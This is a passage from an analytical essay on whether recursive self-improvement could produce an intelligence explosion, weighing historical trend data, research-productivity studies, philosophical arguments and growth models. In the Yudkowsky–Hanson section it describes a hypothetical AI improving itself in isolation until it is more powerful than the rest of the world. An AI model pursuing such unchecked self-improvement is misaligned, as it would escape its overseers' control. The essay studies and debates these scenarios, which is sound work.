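These hindcasts also test Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. If technologies generally improved at a rising percentage rate, forecasts based on recent rates would be too pessimistic, especially over longer periods. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than they forecast. The test is limited because few of the series are long enough for such forecasts and many of the chemical ones end around 1970. Computing may also be an exception. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved super-exponentially over long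 periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may hold only for spans of about 50 years or less. This agrees with the falling doubling times on Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines.

Their error estimates all apply to technologies that improved. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. They chose which technologies to drop using the complete price series, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. Someone in 1960 could easily have expected nuclear power to get cheaper with experience, but in the United States its cost rose by a factor of two or three. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) describes this as negative learning, and argues that the parts of an energy project can get cheaper through different mechanisms, so a single curve for the whole project may be misleading.

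Even for solar power, forecasters have to decide whether to base costs on national or worldwide experience. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares one Moore's-law model with three Wright's-law models for the non-module costs of solar installations. In two of the Wright's-law models, each country's costs depend on its own installations, and in the third they depend on installations worldwide. The paper selects the worldwide model after testing the models on past data. The national models could forecast ever-wider cost differences between countries.

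### Jumps ahead of the trend

Smooth progress in most technologies does not rule out an abrupt break in one of them. AI Impacts looked for such breaks in the past to help estimate the chance of a sudden advance in AI.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention takes it to 800 now, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. A discontinuity in sparse or erratic data could be large without being robust.

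Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 38 trends. Ten events had caused large robust discontinuities:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
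- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- a ceramic superconductor that works at over 90 kelvin

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a sudden jump in a technological trend. Over about a thousand years, explosive power per kilogram had risen from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The cost data are poor, but they show no sign of a similar jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development costs, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920.

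AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. The fastest ships took over a week to cross, while the cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. Ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one was laid eight years later.

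These examples show how much the size of a discontinuity depends on the choice of measure. AI Impacts compared measures of a product's secondary features, such as the size of a ship, with measures closer to what people mainly want from it. The 16 trends in secondary features averaged two large discontinuities each, while the six trends in main performance had none. Engineers can often push one feature to an extreme by giving up others, as the designers of the Paris Gun did by trading accuracy and payload for range.

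Some jumps came from steady progress that the measured record had not captured. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first to do so non-stop, in 1919, was about four times faster than the fastest liner. Anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have anticipated this jump.

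Across the 38 trends, Grace found about one large robust discontinuity per thousand years of data, and these discontinuities accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress. At 0.1 per cent a year, someone who follows a single trend for 25 years has a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one, and someone who follows 40 trends for that long should expect one. A big jump in *some* measure of AI would therefore be much less surprising than a jump in a measure that a forecaster had named in advance.

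The base rate is too high for technology in general because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It started with about ninety suggestions, some found by searching for abrupt-looking graphs. Grace treats the share of trends with a large robust jump, 32 per cent, as an upper bound at best. For the modern period, however, 0.1 per cent a year may be too low for trends of this kind, because most of the discontinuities date from after 1800 and the average also covers long earlier periods with little data. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them easier to achieve after a long stagnation. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, so almost any tall building would have counted as centuries of progress.

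The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, displaced about five times as much water as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships. Assuming exponential growth, it found that the ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend. The case is especially relevant to the singularity because the size of those warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Growth then fell below the hyperbola, as it eventually had to, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

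A jump also matters less if little progress follows it. The tallest of the pyramids reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. By contrast, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the ceramic materials arrived. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward, though none of these cases involved a technology that improved itself.

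### More researchers for the same growth

Price trends do not show how much work went into them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the work by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. In semiconductors, chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity had therefore fallen eighteen-fold, or by about 6.5 per cent a year, and the number of researchers had to double roughly every ten years to maintain the trend. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity everywhere they looked, across industries, products and individual firms.

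The exact figure for chips depends on which researchers are included. Companies also paid people to reduce power consumption and design new kinds of chip, so including them overstates the effort devoted to increasing transistor density. An error of a factor of two or three would still leave a large decline in research productivity.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the working paper, questions why the goal should be a constant percentage improvement. Ideas are getting harder to find by that benchmark, but they became much easier to find if we count the transistors each researcher added to a given area of chip. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density by about three million. If we divide that by 18 to account for the larger number of researchers, each researcher in 2014 was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971.

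Both measures are valid, but percentage growth is the relevant one because the argument about acceleration concerns growth rates. The number of transistors added is also a poor guide to their value, since the first thousand on a chip probably changed more than the latest thousand. If a technology's percentage growth only holds steady while its research workforce grows eighteen-fold, the technology does not have a strong feedback loop of its own.

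Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and scored each from −1 to 1 according to how later authors cited it. A work scores high if later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work, and low if they cite both. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, and many commentators took this as a sign that science was running out of breakthroughs.

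Much of the decline in disruptiveness may come from gaps in the database. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it, because only citations to its references could lower the score. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that such papers were much more common in the early years, and that many had references the database had failed to record. Most of the decline disappeared when they excluded these papers. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains. Citation habits have also changed greatly since 1945, and longer reference lists can lower the score without any change in the science. The eighteen-fold fall in chip research productivity does not depend on citations, so it is much better evidence of diminishing returns.

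### Chollet's claim that science is linear

The AI researcher François Chollet used diminishing returns to argue against the singularity before either of these studies appeared. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he claims that science advances at a roughly constant rate even though the effort behind it grows exponentially. He writes that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and that computers had become a million times faster since 1960. Yet he thinks physics advanced, if anything, slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

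Chollet's explanation is that the first people to enter a field make its best discoveries. He illustrates this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends 100 points of effort on the remaining discoveries that give the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact per researcher falls exponentially, and that exponentially growing effort only cancels this out.

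The simulation does not support that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each number is the same fraction of the one before, but 310 is 39 per cent of 801, and 246 is 79 per cent of 310. In the model with a large number of discoveries, total impact grows with the square root of total effort until researchers have spent about a third of the effort that the whole field requires. For a field of 100 discoveries, this rule gives about 820, 340 and 260 points for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's results. The square root of an exponential is another exponential with half the growth rate, so in Chollet's model exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress until the field begins to run out of discoveries.

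Chollet applies the same reasoning to an AI that does AI research. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so its total knowledge approaches a ceiling and its progress falls towards zero. This result depends on the assumption of exponential decline. With the square-root rule from his simulation, and an AI that works at a speed proportional to what it has already learned, knowledge grows linearly until discoveries start to run out, which is neither the stagnation he predicts nor an explosion. He concedes that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to be made.

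Chollet says he chose random distributions because he had no data, and he tells readers to take the model as something from "a random blog". A later note on the page cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as support. They asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from different decades, and the scientists did not rate recent discoveries as much more important than older ones, although there are now far more scientists. The result fits Chollet's impression, but the survey covers only the very best work of each period and relies on opinions about importance.

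Chollet's straight line does not contradict the exponential trends that Farmer and Lafond studied, because they describe different things. Chip density that doubles every two years grows exponentially if we count transistors and linearly if we count doublings. Someone who considers each doubling about equally important will call the progress linear. Chollet is talking about understanding, which has no agreed unit, so the claim that science is linear cannot be tested as it stands. We can test whether output grows more slowly than effort, and the findings of Bloom and colleagues strongly support him on that point.

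### Whether AI could supply the effort

Falling research productivity has not stopped exponential growth so far. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues attribute that growth to large increases in research effort, which offset the decline. Steady progress can therefore continue for decades despite diminishing returns, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. But world population is growing ever more slowly, so the number of human researchers cannot keep growing as fast as it has indefinitely.

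AI could take over part of the work of research. People take decades to train, while a company with enough computing power can run many copies of an AI system. If these copies could do the work of researchers, the research workforce could double in much less than ten years.

The semiconductor figures give a rough idea of what a sudden increase in the number of researchers would do. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity halved with about every five doublings of transistor density. If the number of researchers rose eighteen-fold overnight and then stayed constant, and productivity kept falling at the same rate per doubling, progress would at first be 18 times faster. It would then gradually slow, returning to its old pace after about 14 years, by which time chips would have improved as much as they did from 1971 to 2014. This assumes that 18 times as many researchers would get 18 times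 as much done, without duplicating each other's work or waiting for factories and experiments, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

For the acceleration to continue, better AI would have to add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether this is happening in AI research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since AI coding agents were launched. They see ample evidence that this gain has been rising, and do not rule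 out that it will soon pass the threshold.

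## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

The philosophical case for an intelligence explosion is also weakest on whether AI can improve faster than research problems get harder. Good argued that a machine that designs better machines than people can would lead to an intelligence explosion, and later arguments build on his. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees the better designs, but the explosion needs more support. Chalmers (2010) provides part of that support in *The Singularity*. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it designs better than they do, it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could build, including itself. The new machine is an even better designer, so if every machine does what it can, an endless series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

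An endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the next gains 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. However long this continues, no machine will be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first machine's maker. Good's argument therefore needs two further premises, that the gains do not shrink quickly from one generation to the next and that the generations follow each other quickly. Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as a human-level one, which is a claim about returns, but he gave no argument for it.

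In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) retells a parody of Good's argument that a teacher proposed at one of his talks. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of a teacher's work, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and he thinks the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. Machines have no fixed brain size, so the parody does not refute Good. But the two arguments have the same form, so Good's conclusion must depend on a missing premise about machine design.

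Yudkowsky, a long-standing defender of the intelligence explosion, later focused on how much a mind gains by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called this an open problem.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

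1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much weaker than the forecasts of Vinge or Kurzweil.

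Chalmers supports line 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would behave intelligently. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom object that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and that we would see it in our own past either way, because only planets where it evolved have observers. In his reply, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Line 2 depends on engineers finding a method that they can keep improving, as they usually can with programs and learning algorithms. Brain emulation is an exception, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent, but Chalmers thinks emulated researchers would help find a better method.

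Chalmers bases the explosion in line 3 on a proportionality thesis, which holds that a system's skill at designing other intelligent systems always rises in proportion to its own intelligence. If every generation gains 10 per cent, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of machine, and only until that kind reaches AI++.

Even so, the thesis has to hold fairly closely. If the gains shrink more gently than in the earlier example, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 10 per cent, intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

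Chalmers offers brief evidence for proportionality. He writes that Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human, yet that advantage was enough to produce a computer instead of nothing important. Thorstad objects that a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Turing's achievement may also show that his design ability was far above average.

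Chalmers had already named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He argues that even if intelligence soon stopped rising, machines that think much faster would produce some of the same effects. In his reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. The example also shows the weakness of this argument, because the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster would not get those factories built in a second.

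Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument for AI++ and that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on proportionality. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on proportionality. By his count, about four of them considered the singularity likely and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom tried to explain why returns might stay high. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

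rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much of that work it takes to add one unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion happens if optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low for long enough. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise once the system does much of the design work itself, so the dispute is mainly about recalcitrance.

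Thorstad finds five suggestions in Bostrom's book for why recalcitrance might be low. Three are that engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or give it more and better hardware. Thorstad considers all three plausible but sees no reason to think that the gains would be large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. But one machine could read the whole library, while no person can read more than a tiny part of it, which weakens this objection. Bostrom's other two suggestions are that a single software insight might be enough, and that a system might become general enough in its reasoning to start improving itself. Thorstad replies that both restate the hope for an explosion without adding evidence.

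Bostrom also assumes, in the model that gives an explosion within months, that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1. Human designers contribute a constant amount of work, the system contributes work in proportion to I, and the two amounts are equal at the start. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, then

dI/dt = k(1 + I) × I

If k is set so that the human designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, this gives the figures Thorstad quotes, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The table uses the same starting speed and varies only the recalcitrance.

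| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (I) | 15 months | 2,150 years |

After six months, the three systems would have reached 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4, so early progress would say little about which case applied.

Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence of falling recalcitrance. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each extra unit of capacity took less work than the last. Thorstad replies that effort in the chip industry grew eighteen-fold, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware gains has been increasing.

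That conclusion does not follow from Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance as the work per unit gained, where a unit is an amount rather than a percentage. The work per added transistor fell enormously despite the extra effort. If intelligence had grown in step with transistors, Bostrom's model would still reach infinity after the correction. Thorstad's much better objection is that intelligence does not grow in step with transistors. Unless it does, Moore's law cannot be used to estimate the recalcitrance of intelligence.

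### One system or a whole economy

If recalcitrance is low, meaning that AI is easy to improve, the benefit could go to a single machine or to AI research as a whole. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI could pass a threshold and then improve itself in isolation until it was more powerful than the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow enormously faster, but expected the improvements to spread across many firms.

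Yudkowsky noted that evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but scientists had not redesigned the brain. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own design would close this feedback loop. He thought such a loop would probably either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth requires returns that diminish at just the right rate. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists assembled in Chicago in 1942. They added layers of uranium and graphite without getting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Once each neutron led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron, the reaction doubled every two minutes.

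He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet humans have transformed the planet.

Hanson replied that useful ability consists mostly of a vast stock of specific knowledge and many small innovations. He argued that a single team cannot produce these faster than everyone else combined, so it does better to trade. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who wanted his team to use its own tools to build better tools. The team's inventions included the mouse, but it never got far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky answered that people can share knowledge because their brains are nearly identical, whereas AIs with different designs might be unable to use each other's knowledge.

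Later AI systems support Hanson and Yudkowsky on different points. As Hanson would expect, these systems learn from an enormous stock of human writing, and several companies have built systems of similar ability. But the systems learn with fairly simple, general methods, and people enter much less of their knowledge piece by piece than Hanson's picture suggested. People still directed most AI research during this period, so these results don't test what Yudkowsky expects once AI can do that research alone.

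Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, would probably be continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have sped up research. He also expected that with many companies looking for ways to improve AI, few big improvements would be left for a single project to find. Christiano proposed that in a slow takeoff, the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, around six times the present rate.

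Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees by noting that evolution did not select for scientific ability, so it could appear suddenly as a by-product. He argued that AI companies work on useful abilities directly, so they should find the intermediate steps. The history of technology gives this argument some support, since AI Impacts found no large discontinuities in the six trends that measured a product's main performance.

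In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI systems from having much effect on the economy before a far stronger one arrived. Progress could then be continuous in the laboratory but look abrupt to everyone outside it. A continuous takeoff can also be very fast, as in Bostrom's curve, which has no jumps before month 18.

### Thorstad's reasons to expect slower growth

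Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that intelligence will grow so quickly for so long, though he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. The first is that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it should have a low prior probability and needs strong evidence. How low the prior should be depends on what the growth is compared with. Few quantities grow this way for long, but the world economy has already sped up far beyond anything in its earlier history. Chalmers's version, which allows centuries, also needs much less evidence than a takeoff within days or months.

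Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60 per cent, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad says AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

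Many defenders accept this. Thorstad notes that Roodman and Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-driven growth, build diminishing returns into their models. They answer that the supply of AI researchers could grow fast enough to compensate, so the outcome depends on the size of both effects.

Bottlenecks are another objection to an intelligence explosion. If nine of a process's ten equally long steps become almost instantaneous and the tenth can't speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. AI research needs chips, factories and electricity as well as ideas, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. A defender can reply that clever designers would find ways to use less of whatever is slow. They would have to do so repeatedly, because a single tenfold speed-up would transform research but not raise intelligence by several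 orders of magnitude.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical constraints. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers had acknowledged such limits but argued that human thought is unlikely to be close to them, and that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that software could improve a long way on existing chips, in which case an explosion could begin without new factories. These replies are fairly convincing that the physical limits are distant, but they don't settle how much AI researchers can learn without more computing power for experiments.

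Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad challenges defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially.

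Chess and Go are poor examples because their ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 Elo points gives expected odds of about ten to one, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds exponentially against a fixed opponent. Thorstad's hardware example is stronger. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

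### Intelligence, its scale and its surroundings

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so he restricted the argument to measures that agree with our intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions mostly provide a ranking. We can judge that a person is more intelligent than a mouse, but not whether the person is ten times or a million times as intelligent.

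Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It starts from a single ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can create systems that program even better. The next question is which other abilities would increase along with it. Chalmers finds such an increase more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and calls the strength of these correlations an open question. This version is easier to test, and it allows for a machine that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at politics.

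Faster thinking may not amount to greater intelligence. Walsh, adapting Vinge's example, writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, though Chalmers agrees with Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw.

Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but without a runaway increase in intelligence. His main objection is that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to learn. He wrote that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that this had done nothing to improve the learning algorithms, which people still had to design. That was a fair description in 2016, but AI systems now help with AI research. Walsh's distinction therefore now raises the question of how much they help, which Cunningham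 and colleagues have tried to estimate.

He also sees no reason why an explosion should start at the human level of intelligence. He argues that anyone who says people are clever enough to build the first self-improving machine is assuming the conclusion. Chalmers agrees that the process could in principle begin below the human level, and he thinks our ability to program and to simulate physical systems gives some reason to believe we can start it.

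Walsh adds that intelligence may have unknown limits, which need not lie far above our own level. Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. The human brain had to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, but engineers face neither restriction. Walsh is right that no computer, however fast, could solve every problem. But people can't solve the problems that are beyond any computer either, so a machine can far surpass people without solving them.

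In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that a brain is intelligent only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and a child who grows up without human contact does not acquire ordinary human abilities. Chollet argues that most of what we call human intelligence exists in books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain or one machine removes only one bottleneck. He adds that no human has yet designed anything more intelligent than a human, and that civilisation improves itself as a whole.

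Yudkowsky replied the same year that chimpanzees who live among people do not become engineers, so the brain matters as well as its surroundings. He added that humans have walked on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it. Chalmers had already answered similar objections about embodiment and culture by suggesting that an AI could have a robotic body and live among other intelligent systems, or that engineers could simulate its surroundings. These replies weaken the claim that a machine could never become far more intelligent than people. They give less support to the idea that this could happen quickly, because an AI that learns from the world has to wait for experiments, construction and other people.

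Philosophical argument can show that an intelligence explosion is possible and identify what it would require. The gains must continue over many generations, the generations must be short, and growth in one ability must also improve other important abilities. A finite-time singularity has stricter conditions. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the generation times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity. Because none of the arguments specify the size of a gain or the length of a generation, their premises are compatible with a takeoff of months or of many centuries.

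## Mathematical models of self-improving machines

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement start from one equation. Let A be some measure of an AI's ability, and let the speed of improvement depend on the ability it already has:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the speed, and the exponent r determines the kind of growth. If r is 0, ability rises in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, it rises faster than linearly, but by a shrinking percentage each year. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite after a time of 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. Roodman's exponent B for the world economy is r − 1 in this notation.

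The table shows that small differences in r lead to large differences in growth. Each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100 per cent a year.

| Year | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | no finite value |

Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case, because an exponent even slightly above or below 1 eventually makes growth faster or slower than exponential. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1, as in the left-hand column, which shows a thousandfold increase in ten years.

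### When AI supplies the research labour

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that makes explosive growth difficult. In his model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. There are two sources of diminishing returns. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many people working at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because the easiest ideas go first. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by the exponential growth in the number of people available to do research.

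AI changes the model by making L depend on A. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that A now measures how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, where C is the total computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, this reduces to the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β, even with both kinds of diminishing returns.

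If λ is 1, β is the number of times research productivity halves when the technology doubles. For computer chips, β was about 0.2, since productivity halved with roughly every five doublings of transistor density. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity would therefore not prevent a singularity in this model. This result depends on the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to A. The chip industry never had this feedback loop, because human researchers did not multiply or work faster in proportion to the density of the chips they designed.

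In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that this model describes a labour explosion, in which more and more AI researchers of the same ability run on the same computers. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Holding ability fixed makes the model easier to compare with data, but it leaves out the growth in machine intelligence that Good had in mind.

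### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model in which the loop runs through hardware. In Ord's version of the example, computing speed doubles after two years, and AI researchers who run on those computers do the work. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

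2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each time the speed doubles, the time left until year 4 halves, so the speed follows a hyperbola and after t years is 4/(4 − t) times the original.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because someone still has to manufacture the chips. The first four doublings are complete at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, as in the original model. Every later doubling takes three months, so speed grows sixteenfold each year. At year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are about 500 million times as fast at year 10, and their speed never becomes infinite. But the three-month minimum delays a thousandfold increase by only 15 months, from just before year 4 to year 5¼.

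The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that self-improving computers could reach a singularity without improving exponentially. If the first generation takes two years to produce its successor, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛ years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on. That total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

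Ord considers Solomonoff's model instructive but impractical. Sustaining Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital, and there are practical limits to how quickly engineers can bring a new generation of chips into production, especially if the chips require a new method.

### Growth between exponential and singular

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power of A, and that other equations behave differently. His general form is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Raising ability by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral

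t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A singularity occurs at time t* if t* is finite. For f(A) = A², t* = 1/A₀. For f(A) = A, the integral for t* grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A increases without limit, but a singularity also requires the integral to be finite, which is a stricter condition.

The function f(A) = A log A meets the first condition but not the second. It produces doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially but A remains finite at all times. Starting from 2, with time in years, A reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, and 1.1 million after three. A slightly stronger function, such as A × (log A)², produces a singularity.

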